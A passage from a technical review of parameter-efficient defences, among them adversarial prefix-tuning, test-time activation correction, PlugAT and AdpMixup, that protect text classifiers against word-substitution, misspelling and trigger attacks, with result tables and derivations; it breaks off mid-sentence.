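They did this with one ball per word (word-level) and with a single ball for the whole text (sentence-level). They label the two SST-2 runs inconsistently. In one table, the run with a clean accuracy of 93.74% is word-level and the run with 93.57% is sentence-level, but another table swaps the labels, so the runs appear as A and B in the table below. The labels for AG's News and SNLI are consistent.

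| Dataset and training | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, standard | 92.48 | 16.64 | 1.92 | 31.58 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
| SST-2, adversarial, run A | 93.74 | 30.53 | 8.18 | 33.11 | 27.51 | 8.95 |
| SST-2, adversarial, run B | 93.57 | 30.64 | 7.25 | 35.42 | 25.04 | 4.88 |
| AG's News, standard | 86.42 | 43.00 | 24.55 | 43.20 | 43.22 | 52.20 |
| AG's News, word-level | 89.46 | 50.91 | 26.30 | 45.25 | 47.11 | 59.74 |
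| AG's News, sentence-level | 90.18 | 49.97 | 24.87 | 44.54 | 46.41 | 38.11 |
| SNLI, standard | 72.48 | 25.51 | 29.69 | 42.46 | 32.88 | 30.20 |
| SNLI, word-level | 77.22 | 27.43 | 28.58 | 46.83 | 34.94 | 35.76 |
| SNLI, sentence-level | 78.99 | 25.75 | 28.26 | 44.54 | 31.94 | 41.77 |

The mix-up on SST-2 matters little for PWWS, because the two runs differ by only two of the 1,821 test sentences. Both runs gained about 14 points under PWWS and between 16 and 19 under TextBugger, but applying the same training to all of GPT-2's weights gave better results against every attack.

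The prefix gained much less against VIPER and universal triggers. This fits the limits of embedding-space training, since a visual look-alike usually changes how the tokenizer splits a word, and a trigger adds three tokens to the front of the input. TextBugger also edits characters, but Yang and Liu's version substitutes whole words too, and perturbed word vectors imitate those substitutions more closely.

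On the other two datasets, some of the apparent gain in robustness comes from higher ordinary accuracy. On SST-2, adversarial training cut the share of correctly classified sentences that PWWS flipped from about 82% to 67%. On AG's News, the share fell from 50% to 43% with word-level training. On SNLI, it barely changed, from 64.8% to 64.5%, and sentence-level training raised it to 67.4%. The adversarially trained SNLI models therefore classified more texts correctly under PWWS only because they classified more correctly without an attack.

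Yang and Liu used the same bound and step size for every experiment, so a bound that suits short film reviews may suit SNLI less well. They also trained for 100 epochs on SST-2 and 25 on the two larger datasets. Neither fact explains why clean accuracy on SNLI rose by 5 to 7 points while resistance to PWWS did not change.

### Perturbation as a way to improve ordinary accuracy

In *PTP*, Chen, Huang and Cheng (2023) aim mainly for that rise in clean accuracy. They noticed that prompt tuning results depend heavily on the random seed. On RTE, the small dataset of sentence pairs, the variance over five runs with RoBERTa-large was 1.45 for prompt tuning and 0.12 for full fine-tuning. They plotted the loss around a training input and found sharp peaks, so a slight change to the input could raise the loss greatly. Training on perturbed inputs should flatten those peaks.

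Their method updates the prompt twice for each batch, once on the clean texts and once on perturbed versions with the same labels. They tried four kinds of perturbation:

- random Gaussian noise added to a few of the word vectors
- mask tokens in place of randomly chosen words
- PGD on the word vectors, with a bound on the change to each number instead of on the overall length
- word substitutions from A2T, an attack that its designers built to run fast enough for use during training

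Chen and colleagues tested these on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. With BERT-large, PGD beat ordinary prompt tuning by 1.94 points on average. Averaging their published scores for the other methods in the same way gives gains of about 1.65 points for random noise, 1.5 for random masking and 0.45 for word substitutions. Random noise alone therefore gave most of PGD's improvement, and searching for the worst case added only about 0.3 points. The extra update on each batch can't be the main cause of the gains either, because the word-substitution version also had it and gained much less.

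All four versions also reduced the variance between seeds. In the low-data experiments, the two adversarial versions reduced it more than the two random ones, so the worst-case search may improve stability more than average accuracy.

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues froze the model and trained prompt vectors in every layer, as in a prefix. In the experiments with only 32 training examples per task, they used prompts at the input layer and also trained the language model's weights. They perturbed the input in both settings, but neither setting combined a frozen model with a soft prompt at the input layer alone.

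They also ran no attacks. They say they wanted better performance rather than adversarial robustness, and they measured accuracy on unaltered texts. A flatter loss around the training texts might make a classifier harder to fool, but Yang and Liu's results on SNLI show that a perturbed prefix can become several points more accurate without becoming harder to fool. PTP is therefore evidence that perturbation stabilises the training of prompts, but not that the resulting classifiers withstand word substitutions or misspellings.

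### The cost of ten extra passes

On SST-2, an epoch took 3.7 minutes on a GPU with standard prefix-tuning and 17.7 with adversarial prefix-tuning, or about 6 hours versus nearly 30 over 100 epochs. The gap was wider on the larger datasets. An epoch went from 19.7 minutes to 223.0 on AG's News and from 55.4 to 641.1 on SNLI, where 25 epochs of adversarial training took about eleven days.

Those last two ratios are both a little over eleven, as expected, because ten steps on the perturbation and one update of the prefix require eleven passes through the model instead of one. The ratio on SST-2 is probably lower because fixed overhead takes up much of the time when the dataset is small and the sentences are short.

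Yang and Liu therefore also compared the two methods on equal training time. Adversarial training completed 20 epochs in the time standard training took to complete 100. The two adversarial runs had clean accuracies of 89.51% and 90.88%, below the standard prefix's 92.48%, so adversarial training improved clean accuracy only when it ran longer.

Stopping after 20 epochs instead of 100 made the prefix somewhat more robust. Accuracy under PWWS was 32.02% and 34.71% in the two runs, a few points higher than after 100 epochs. Yang and Liu describe the improvement as slight, which is fair for PWWS but not for VIPER, where accuracy was 17.35% and 22.41% after 20 epochs and only 7.25% and 8.18% after 100. Apparently, over the last 80 epochs the prefix came to fit clean-looking text and perturbations of its word vectors more closely, and lost some resistance to a kind of change that training never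 included. Something similar happened when Yang and Liu trained a prefix on texts from a single attack program. It is hard to say where the best stopping point is, because there were only two runs at each length and each epoch count was tested on one dataset.

### An objective that the prefix failed to learn

Many stronger adversarial methods for whole models don't simply minimise the loss on perturbed inputs. They ask the model to classify the clean text correctly and to give nearly the same prediction when its word vectors move. Yang and Liu tried this for the prefix, with an objective that amounts to

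$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\big(f(\mathrm{emb}(x);\theta),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid\mathrm{emb}(x))\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid\mathrm{emb}(x)+r)\big)\right],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's predicted distribution over the next word, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction for the perturbed input departs from the prediction for the clean one. The weight $\beta$ sets how much consistency counts against correctness.

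The training failed. With $\beta=1$, clean accuracy on the SST-2 development set was zero for the first 15 epochs, rose to about 27% at the 17th, and fell back to zero by the 19th. With $\beta=4$, it stayed at zero for all 20 epochs.

An accuracy of zero is much worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A model with a two-label output layer could hardly score so low, but this model can output any word in GPT-2's vocabulary, and it was presumably producing words other than "positive" and "negative". The consistency term may have encouraged this. A model that gives the same answer to every input has a divergence of exactly zero, even if the answer is useless, and a larger $\beta$ favors that solution more strongly.

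Yang and Liu suggest that this objective is hard to optimise because the prefix has too few parameters. That may be part of the reason, but a prefix of the same size reached about 90% clean accuracy within 20 epochs on the simpler adversarial objective, so its size alone didn't prevent it from learning the task. They could have tried a value of $\beta$ below 1, or started from a prefix that already classified clean texts well. They also didn't train all of GPT-2's weights on the same objective, which would have shown whether the difficulty came from using a prefix.

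Because of this failure and the long training time, they left out FreeLB and other more recent methods that they say mostly rely on the same divergence term. Their figures therefore measure only the simplest form of adversarial training, and a better-designed version might make prefixes more robust than these results suggest.

### Moving activations back towards familiar ones

Yang and Liu's own method adjusts the prefix when the classifier receives a text and leaves training unchanged. It assumes that ordinary data occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs and that adversarial examples tend to lie outside it. If an altered review produces unusual activations inside GPT-2, a small change to the prefix might return them to normal, which might restore the correct label.

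The method has three steps. It first runs the training texts through the model with its trained prefix and keeps the set $S_C$ of texts that the model classifies correctly. For each text $c$ in $S_C$, it records the activation $h^{(j)}_{o,c}$ in layer $j$ at the output position $o$, where the model is about to give its answer. Each activation has $d=1{,}024$ numbers, and stacking the activations as rows gives an $|S_C| \times d$ matrix $H_C^{(j)}$.

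Second, find the directions in which these activations vary most. This is principal component analysis, or PCA. Subtract the average activation from every row to get $\tilde H_C^{(j)}$ and factorise the result:

$$\tilde H_C^{(j)}=U^{(j)}\Sigma^{(j)}V^{(j)\top},\qquad Q^{(j)}=V_p^{(j)\top}V_p^{(j)}.$$

In Yang and Liu's notation, the rows of $V_p^{(j)}$ are the $p$ most important directions. Multiplying an activation by $Q^{(j)}$ projects it onto the subspace these directions span, and multiplying it by $I-Q^{(j)}$ gives the remainder.

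Third, when a batch of test texts arrives, add an extra prefix $P'_\psi$ to the trained prefix $P_\theta$, so that each prefix position $i$ holds $P_\theta[i]+P'_\psi[i]$. Record the activations $H_T^{(j)}$ for the batch and adjust the extra prefix to shrink the part outside the subspace:

$$\min_{\psi}\;\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\left\|H_T^{(j)}\big(I-Q^{(j)}\big)\right\|_2.$$

They correct the bottom $N=3$ layers and take five or ten optimisation steps per batch. GPT-2 and the original prefix stay fixed. For batches of more than one text, they also subtract the batch's average activation before measuring the distance.

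The loss contains no labels, because the labels of new texts are unknown. It measures only how far an activation is from the subspace, not where in the subspace it ends up. Suppose the familiar activations all lie on the horizontal axis, with positive reviews on the right and negative ones on the left. An altered positive review at $(-3,4)$ is a distance of 4 from the axis. Moving it straight down to $(-3,0)$ reduces the loss to zero but leaves it among the negative reviews. The correction can restore the right label only if the alteration that pushed the activation off the axis also pushed it to the wrong side.

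### Higher scores, often close to chance

On SST-2, the correction greatly raised accuracy without any adversarial training. It also worked with an adversarially trained prefix (run A).

| SST-2 | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prefix | 92.48 | 16.64 | 1.92 | 31.58 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
| Standard, corrected | 92.59 | 50.36 | 44.65 | 58.54 | 46.68 | 85.72 |
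| Adversarial prefix | 93.74 | 30.53 | 8.18 | 33.11 | 27.51 | 8.95 |
| Adversarial, corrected | 93.79 | 57.55 | 43.60 | 60.68 | 57.17 | 91.05 |

The correction's most impressive result was against universal triggers, which cut the standard prefix's accuracy by 87 points. The correction recovered 81 of those points. Yang and Liu found that adversarial training had no comparable effect, whether they trained the prefix or the whole model.

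For the other four attacks, the corrected standard prefix scored between 44.65% and 58.54% on a task where random guessing scores 50%. The correction recovered between 44% and 47% of the accuracy lost to each attack. If it had simply replaced the wrong answers caused by the attacks with random guesses, it would have recovered about half. The scores are therefore consistent with a correction that stops the model from giving the attacker's preferred answer but does not often recover the review's meaning.

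The two other datasets fit this explanation fairly well. On AG's News, where guessing scores 25%, the correction raised accuracy under PWWS from 43.00% to 53.91% but left it almost unchanged under VIPER, at 24.93%. On SNLI, where guessing scores 33%, it raised accuracy under PWWS from 25.51% to 34.68% and under VIPER from 29.69% to 33.64%. Triggers were again the exception. Accuracy under them was 76.47% on AG's News and 71.03% on SNLI, and the SNLI figure is less than two points below clean accuracy.

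The adversarially trained prefix did better after correction, at 57% or more against three of the four attacks that alter the sentence itself. The correction probably recovers some meaning when it starts from a more robust prefix, or else the prefix still classified many of the altered texts correctly and the correction didn't change those results.

### Which layers to correct

Yang and Liu varied the number of corrected layers on the SST-2 development set, counting from either the bottom or the top of the network. Correcting the bottom layers worked better. They suggest that an altered word causes a small early error that grows as it passes upwards, so a correction near the top comes too late. Against alterations within the sentence, correcting any number of bottom layers up to 15 gave similar results.

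Correcting three layers worked much better against triggers than correcting more. A three-token trigger shifts every word of the review three places to the right, and the lower layers carry more information about position, which may be why correcting only those layers is so effective. In one example, the trigger "lifts mates who" made the model label the review "it 's just filler" positive. With three layers corrected, the model labeled it negative again and gave most weight to the word "filler", but with all 24 corrected, it still labeled the review positive.

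The correction had a different effect on misspelled reviews such as "One from te hart". The final layer spread its attention almost evenly over the input instead of concentrating on a few positions. Yang and Liu warn that attention weights are a poor guide to which words matter. Attention would also naturally spread out if the model could no longer identify which word to rely on. But in this example the model did return to the correct label.

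### One text at a time, of unknown origin

A deployed classifier may have to label each text as it arrives, so Yang and Liu repeated the SST-2 test with a batch size of one. Accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point under the four attacks within the sentence, but fell from 85.72% to 73.09% under triggers.

Part of the reason is that subtracting the batch average is impossible with one text, since the text is its own average and the result would be zero. For batches of two, accuracy under triggers was 84.73% with the subtraction and 78.20% without it. The rest of the difference may come from the trigger, which is the same in every text, so a larger batch gives more evidence of what the extra prefix should undo. Subtracting the average of the training activations instead of the batch average solved the problem on SST-2 and raised accuracy for single texts to 87.92%, although accuracy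 under VIPER fell from 43.99% to 40.25%.

Batch size made more difference on AG's News. With the standard prefix, reducing the batch size to one lowered accuracy under PWWS from 53.91% to 46.47% and raised it under VIPER from 24.93% to 35.82%. Another drawback of larger batches is that the label a text gets can depend on the other texts in its batch.

A harder problem is that the defender doesn't know which texts an attacker has altered. The main experiments didn't test this, because Yang and Liu chose the learning rate and the number of steps separately for each kind of test data. Clean accuracy is then easy to preserve, since a low enough learning rate leaves the prefix practically unchanged. For a more realistic test, they mixed two kinds of text in equal parts, used the settings that worked best against triggers for every text, and corrected the prefix for one text at a time. On a mixture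 of clean and TextBugger texts, the correction raised the adversarially trained prefix's accuracy from 60.65% to 69.71%. With separate settings for each half, it would have reached 74.66%.

They report only the average for each mixture, but we can estimate clean accuracy from these averages. The mixture of TextBugger texts and texts with triggers scored 70.04%, and the mixture of the same TextBugger texts and clean texts scored 69.71%, so clean accuracy was about 0.7 points below accuracy under triggers. The mixtures with PWWS texts imply a gap of about 1.1 points. With settings chosen for triggers, accuracy under triggers should be close to the 87.37% that they report for batches of one. Clean accuracy would then be between 86% and 87%, more than seven points below the 94.12% with settings chosen for clean texts. The same estimate for AG's News gives a loss of at most 2.5 points. On SST-2,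 then, a defender who has to use the same settings for all texts would lose a noticeable amount of accuracy on clean ones.

The method is quick to set up on small datasets. Recording activations and fitting the subspaces took one minute for SST-2, but 12 hours for SNLI. The projection matrices for three layers occupy 12 MB, about six times as much as the prefix but under 2% of the model. At test time, the correction took 1.0 minute for the 1,821 SST-2 sentences, compared with 0.3 minutes for ordinary testing. For a test set, this is negligible next to adversarial training, as Yang and Liu say, but the correction adds time for every text. At these rates, the added time would exceed the extra time needed for adversarial training after about 3.6 million sentences.

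### Did the attacks face the corrected model?

Yang and Liu don't say that they reran the attacks after adding the correction, and their descriptions suggest that they didn't. They describe altering the test set first and then tuning the extra prefix on the altered texts, and their worked examples use the same altered sentence for both the original prefix and the corrected one. TextBugger and the trigger search both need gradients, so a proper attack on the corrected model would also have to follow those gradients through the five or ten optimisation steps. Yang and Liu don't describe doing this.

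If so, the corrected scores come from a static evaluation, and we would expect scores near chance, because texts found by attacking one model often don't cause errors in another model that is no more robust.

The same doubt may apply to VIPER and SCPN, although they don't use the classifier to guide their changes and should produce similar texts for any model. Such an attack would normally push accuracy on a two-label task towards 50%, but VIPER cut the standard prefix's accuracy to 1.92%. Either the attack software tried several versions of each text and kept one that worked, or the prefix often answered with a word that was neither label. In the first case, the altered texts would also depend on the uncorrected model. In the second, the correction could reach about 50% just by getting the model to answer with one of the two labels.

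The recovery from triggers is harder to attribute to chance, since the corrected model came close to its clean accuracy on all three datasets. The correction can therefore neutralise a trigger that an attacker found earlier. However, an attacker with access to the corrected classifier could search for a new trigger that works despite the correction. That search would be slower, because each trial would include tuning the extra prefix, but the attacker would need to complete it only once.

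## PlugAT: adversarially trained vectors added to a finished classifier

Zheng and colleagues' PlugAT module attaches to a frozen BERT-base classifier that already works, so unlike Yang and Liu's prefix, it only has to learn the defence. It needs no adjustment at test time, so an attack program can query the defended classifier like any other. TextFooler's query counts differ between defended models, which indicates that Zheng and colleagues attacked each model directly instead of reusing previously altered texts. On SST-2, PlugAT raised accuracy under TextFooler from 4.9% to 20.8%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

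### A base that already knows the task

Zheng and colleagues usually call the frozen model "deployed". They explicitly call it fine-tuned only when they describe moving the module between SST-2 and IMDB, but their other results also suggest that it was. One version of PlugAT trained only 3,840 parameters and still had a clean accuracy of 91.9% on SST-2. That would be surprising if the frozen model were a BERT that had not been fine-tuned, because *P-Tuning v2* (2021) found that prompts placed only at the input often do poorly on smaller models. It is easy to explain if the classifier already labeled 92.5% of the sentences correctly and the module only had to avoid harming that accuracy.

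PlugAT needs a separate fine-tuned BERT and a module for each task, so it lacks the storage saving of Yang and Liu's shared model. It saves storage only for companies that also want to keep the undefended classifier.

The argument that freezing the base model prevents forgetting is also weaker when the base has already been fine-tuned, because whatever fine-tuning overwrote is lost before the module is added. Freezing can only prevent further forgetting during adversarial training.

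### Five vectors at the input, 35 in every layer

The module has two parts. The "input plugin" is a soft prompt of five vectors. The "attention plugin" works like a prefix and supplies 35 trained vectors to the self-attention of each layer. Each word can therefore attend to 40 added positions in every layer. SST-2 sentences average 19 words, so the added positions typically outnumber the words.

Zheng and colleagues found a prefix alone hard to optimise, as Yang and Liu had, so they combined it with input vectors. In their training curves, the version with input vectors starts at a higher accuracy, both on clean texts and under attack, and fluctuates less.

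### Where the 9.9 million parameters are

The vectors make up only part of the 9.9 million trainable parameters that Zheng and colleagues report. Nearly all the rest belong to a small network that produces the attention vectors during training. The network takes a trained starting vector of 768 numbers, reduces it to 512, applies tanh and expands the result.

The matrix sizes in their formula don't fit together, and would add up to only about 5.3 million over 12 layers. If each layer instead has its own working network from 768 numbers to 512 and back, the module has 9.78 million parameters, which rounds to 9.8 million. The reported figure fits better if one network produces the vectors for all the layers at once, with a separate key and value for each:

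| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 35 × 768 | 26,880 |
| First network layer | 768 × 512 + 512 | 393,728 |
| Second network layer | 512 × 18,432 + 18,432 | 9,455,616 |
| Input vectors | 5 × 768 | 3,840 |
| Total | | 9,880,064 |

The 18,432 outputs are two vectors of 768 numbers for each of 12 layers. Zheng and colleagues describe the parameters as independent in each layer, which fits separate networks better, so the arrangement remains uncertain. In both cases, the network holds more than 96% of the parameters counted.

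After training, a company can compute the vectors once, save them and discard the network, because the network's inputs are trained constants and its output is the same for every review. Li and Liang (2021) drop their own network this way in *Prefix-Tuning*. With a key and a value for each position, the company then stores 648,960 numbers, or about 2.6 MB at four bytes each, instead of nearly 40 MB. So PlugAT trains about four times as many parameters as a standard set of adapters in BERT-base, but its saved file can be about a quarter as large as theirs.

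Like Yang and Liu, Zheng and colleagues use the network to keep training stable. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024) offers a further explanation, that the network helps by producing keys and values from a common source. This gives them a shared structure, which was important for good performance in the paper's experiments. These results concern ordinary accuracy, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test PlugAT without the network.

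### The training loop

PlugAT builds on FreeLB, which Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) developed for training whole models. For each batch, the loop runs as follows.

1. Start from a small random perturbation of the word vectors.
2. Move the perturbation 0.03 along the gradient, as in PGD.
3. If the perturbation is now longer than 0.1, shrink it to that length.
4. Check whether training on this perturbation would raise the loss on the clean text. If so, go back to the previous perturbation and stop searching. Otherwise, repeat from step 2, up to a total of two moves.
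5. Update the module once to lower the loss on the perturbed text.

The printed formula for the random start may contain a misprint. Zhu and colleagues draw each number uniformly from a fixed range and divide it by the square root of $N$, the count of numbers in the perturbation. Zheng and colleagues' formula divides by $N$ itself. For a review of 20 tokens, $N$ is 15,360, and with their range of ±0.05 the starting perturbation has a length of about 0.029 when divided by the square root of $N$ and 0.0002 when divided by $N$. Dividing by $N$ therefore means the search effectively starts from the clean text.

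Step 3 then has no effect. Even from the longer start, two moves of 0.03 can bring the perturbation to a length of at most about 0.089, which is below the stated bound of 0.1. With these settings, the number and size of the moves limit the attack.

Step 5 is also uncertain. The printed algorithm updates the module on the last accepted perturbation, but Zheng and colleagues also say that they use a "free" strategy similar to FreeLB's. In FreeLB, the backward pass in step 2 can also produce gradients for the trainable parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients over the search and makes one update at the end. With two moves, exact FreeLB would train on the random start and the perturbation after the first move, but not the one after the second. The module may therefore have trained on milder perturbations than the printed algorithm would use.

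### When a perturbation counts as harmful

The check in step 4 is the new part of the method. It is also the only part of the loop that protects accuracy on clean texts, because the loss in step 5 includes only perturbed ones.

Zheng and colleagues derive the check from influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for more. Let $\phi$ be the module's parameters, and suppose that training has reached a minimum of the average loss. Now give one perturbed text $X'$ a small extra weight $\lambda$. At the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero:

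$$\nabla_\phi \bar L(\phi)+\lambda\,\nabla_\phi L(X',\phi)=0,$$

where $\bar L$ is the average loss over the perturbed training texts. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\phi}{d\lambda}+\nabla_\phi L(X',\phi)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\phi}{d\lambda}=-H^{-1}\nabla_\phi L(X',\phi).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\bar L$. By the chain rule, the loss on the clean text $X$ changes at the rate

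$$F(X',X)=\nabla_\phi L(X,\phi)^{\top}\frac{d\phi}{d\lambda}=-\nabla_\phi L(X,\phi)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi L(X',\phi).$$

A positive $F$ means that more training on $X'$ would make the model worse on $X$. The Hessian of a model with millions of parameters is far too large to compute, so Zheng and colleagues leave it out:

$$F(X',X)\approx-\nabla_\phi L(X,\phi)\cdot\nabla_\phi L(X',\phi).$$

The simplified rule also has a more direct justification that doesn't assume training has finished. A gradient step on $X'$ with learning rate $\tau$ changes $\phi$ by $-\tau\nabla_\phi L(X',\phi)$, so it changes the clean loss by about $-\tau$ times the dot product of the two gradients.

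Suppose the module has two parameters and the clean text's gradient is $(2,1)$. After the first move, the perturbed text's gradient is $(1,-1)$. Its dot product with the clean gradient is $2-1=1$, so $F=-1$ and the loop accepts the move. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on this perturbation would change the parameters by $(-0.1,0.1)$ and lower the clean loss by about 0.1. After the second move, the perturbed text's gradient is $(1,-3)$. The dot product is $2-3=-1$, so $F=1$. Training on this perturbation would change the parameters by $(-0.1,0.3)$ and raise the clean loss by about 0.1. The loop therefore rejects the second move and trains on the perturbation from the first.

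### A shortcut through the last layer

To save more computation, Zheng and colleagues calculate $F$ from the last linear layer alone. They justify leaving out the Hessian by citing *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021). In that study, influence scores with and without the Hessian ranked the training examples similarly for BERT on SST-2 and on a dataset of sentence pairs. Scores from the top five layers and from the last layer alone also gave similar rankings. Computing the scores for one test sentence took about five minutes with five layers and less than a hundredth of a second with one.

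But Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared rankings, while PlugAT's rule uses only the sign of $F$. Two methods can rank examples in nearly the same order and still differ in which examples get the sign that marks them as harmful.

If the last linear layer is the classifier's output layer, as in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' work, the rule becomes much cruder than it looks. That layer computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$ from the text's features $h$, and the gradient for its weights is $(p-y)h^\top$. Write $h'$ and $p'$ for the features and probabilities of the perturbed text. The dot product of the two gradients is

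$$\big[(p-y)\cdot(p'-y)\big]\,(h\cdot h').$$

Both texts have the same correct label. For that label, $p-y$ and $p'-y$ are both negative or zero, and for every other label they are both positive or zero. The first factor is therefore never negative, however wrong the prediction on the perturbed text is. For a single text, the rule rejects a perturbation only if it changes the features enough to make $h\cdot h'$ negative (or below −1 if the calculation includes the bias). A batch with several labels can produce other conflicts because it combines the gradients of different texts, and the printed algorithm seems to make one decision for the whole batch.

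The output layer is also frozen, so the rule would reject perturbations because training on them would push that layer in a harmful direction, even though the layer never changes. The rule could still work as a rough warning that a perturbation has changed the text's features too much. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often it rejected a perturbation.

### What each part contributes

Zheng and colleagues removed one part of PlugAT at a time and attacked the result with TextFooler on the SST-2 development set. The attack success rates are calculated from the two accuracies.

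| Version | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Queries per text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PlugAT | 92.6 | 20.8 | 126.5 | 78% |
| No rejection rule | 91.5 | 21.5 | 128.2 | 77% |
| No input vectors | 92.1 | 16.7 | 114.6 | 82% |
| No attention vectors | 91.9 | 6.3 | 101.2 | 93% |
| Undefended BERT | 92.5 | 4.9 | 98.5 | 95% |

The rejection rule appears to trade a little robustness for clean accuracy, as it should. But the development set has only 872 sentences, so the 1.1-point gain in clean accuracy amounts to about ten sentences and the 0.7-point loss under attack to about six. With one figure for each version, differences this small could come from the random seed. Zheng and colleagues also didn't compare the rule with the simpler remedy used in PTP, where Chen and colleagues trained on the clean texts alongside the perturbed ones.

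Most of the defence comes from the attention vectors. Without them, PlugAT classified only about 12 more sentences correctly under attack than the undefended classifier. The input vectors add 4.1 points when the attention vectors are present but only 1.4 on their own. This fits the explanation that the input vectors mainly help the rest of the module to train.

The comparison is too uneven to show that a soft prompt at the input can't defend a classifier. The input part has five vectors with 3,840 numbers in total. The attention part has 35 positions in each layer and supplies at least 322,560 numbers, and a network of millions of weights helps to train them. Zheng and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.00001, which may be too low for a few vectors trained directly. A version with 40 input vectors and no attention vectors, trained at its own best learning rate, would have been a fairer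 test.

Evidence from ordinary tasks suggests that more input vectors would help only up to a point. Li and Liang trained vectors that made a frozen GPT-2 describe restaurants from tables of facts, and measured overlap with human descriptions using BLEU, a score out of 100. One input vector scored 48.1, ten scored 62.2 and twenty scored 61.9, while a prefix in every layer scored 69.7. Five vectors may therefore be too few, but beyond about ten, where the vectors are added seems to matter more than how many there are. In *P-Tuning v2*, the gap between input-only prompts and full fine-tuning narrowed as models grew, and had largely closed at 10 billion parameters. A soft prompt too weak to defend BERT-base might do better on a much larger model, though neither paper measured robustness to attacks.

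### How many attention vectors

Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of attention vectors per layer in steps of five. On both SST-2 and IMDB, accuracy under attack rose up to about 35 vectors and then fell slightly. Li and Liang saw the same pattern in performance without attacks, where the best prefix length was 10 for describing tables and 200 for summarising news. Prefixes longer than these fitted the training data better but did slightly worse on new data, which suggests overfitting.

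Zheng and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger number of trainable parameters. If one network produces all the vectors, that can't be the main reason, because going from 5 to 35 adds only 23,040 parameters to about 9.86 million. Even with a separate network in each layer, the count grows by only about 3%. A likelier reason is that each word has seven times as many trained positions to draw on, so the module can respond differently to different texts.

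They chose the length of 35 from these curves. The main SST-2 results come from the same development set, so the 20.8% may be slightly higher than PlugAT would achieve on sentences not used to choose the length.

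## Separate clean and adversarial adapters mixed for each input

In PlugAT, one module handles both clean and attacked texts, so making it more robust can lower its accuracy on clean texts. Nguyen and Le's AdpMixup uses two adapters on the same frozen encoder, one trained on clean texts and the other on texts altered by a known attack program. For each new text, the method averages the two adapters' weights in a ratio that depends on how certain their predictions are. With RoBERTa, this raised accuracy on attacked texts by about 20 points and left accuracy on clean texts almost unchanged. But the attacked texts were a fixed set made in advance, so the scores are weak evidence of how the mixed classifier would perform against an attacker who could query it.

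### Mixing weights instead of texts

Write $\theta_0$ for the frozen encoder, and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{adv}}$ for the weights of the two trained adapters. The mixed model has the weights

$$\theta=\theta_0+\beta\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}+(1-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{adv}}.$$

With $\beta=1$ it uses only the clean adapter, and with $\beta=0$ only the adversarial one.

The method's name comes from mixup, a technique that trains a model on blends of two examples and their labels. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied mixup to attacked texts by blending the vectors that BERT computes for them in its upper layers. Nguyen and Le object that a blend of two texts is not itself a text. With adapters, a developer can cover a new attack by training one more small module without changing the others.

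They argue that mixing weights should keep the benefits of mixing data. Their derivation shows only that the two approaches match at the extremes, where both amount to training on a single kind of text. It doesn't cover the blends in between, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

### Why adapters average better than whole models

Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a network that performs badly, even when both originals work well. For example, an adapter with one hidden unit and no nonlinear function adds $W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}h$ to its input $h$. This equals $h$ whether both weights are $1$ or both are $-1$, because the signs cancel. Averaging those two adapters sets both weights to zero, so the result adds nothing. Averaging therefore works only if the two networks have learned to do the task in similar ways.

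Nguyen and Le's explanation is that models average well when their weights are close together, and two models with different adapters share all their other weights. If two adapters conflict, the frozen encoder's features remain, whereas averaging two conflicting whole models changes every layer at once, and errors in the lower layers pass into higher layers that are equally disturbed.

Work on image classifiers provides some support for mixing clean and adversarial adapters. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) gave an 86-million-parameter model two versions of one 768-number input vector, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and trained all the other weights on both kinds of image. The model classified 83.76% of clean images correctly with the clean vector, and 52.19% of images correctly under attack with the adversarial vector.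 Shifting a weighted average of the two vectors from one toward the other smoothly traded one kind of accuracy for the other. When Rebuffi and colleagues averaged two whole, separately trained models instead, both accuracies dropped as soon as the mixing began.

Their shared weights had adjusted to both kinds of image, though, whereas AdpMixup's encoder stays frozen and its two adapters are trained separately. Closer evidence comes from *Marrying Adapters and Mixup to Efficiently Enhance the Adversarial Robustness* (Nguyen and Le, 2024), an earlier version of the AdpMixup paper. Nguyen and Le averaged a RoBERTa trained on clean SST-2 sentences with one trained on sentences altered by PWWS. Moving from the clean model to an equal mixture lowered clean accuracy from 95.9% to 65.4% and raised accuracy on attacked texts only from 67.7% to 71.5%. When they mixed adapters instead, both accuracies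 changed much less. With TextFooler in place of PWWS, however, the equal mixture of whole models still had a clean accuracy of 94.8%.

### Choosing the ratio from entropy

The right value of $\beta$ depends on whether someone has attacked the text, which the classifier doesn't know. Nguyen and Le estimate it from entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is:

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. With two classes, $H$ runs from 0 for complete certainty to $\ln 2\approx0.693$ for an even split. They expect the clean adapter to be confident about clean texts and close to an even split on attacked ones. Its entropy gives the first of two terms,

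$$\alpha_{\text{clean}}=\frac{\max_{\text{clean}}-H_{\text{clean}}}{\max_{\text{clean}}-\min_{\text{clean}}},$$

where the maximum and minimum come from the clean adapter's predictions on 100 clean training texts.

The second term comes from the adversarial adapter in the opposite way. Nguyen and Le describe it only in words, as a "minimum normalization", which presumably means

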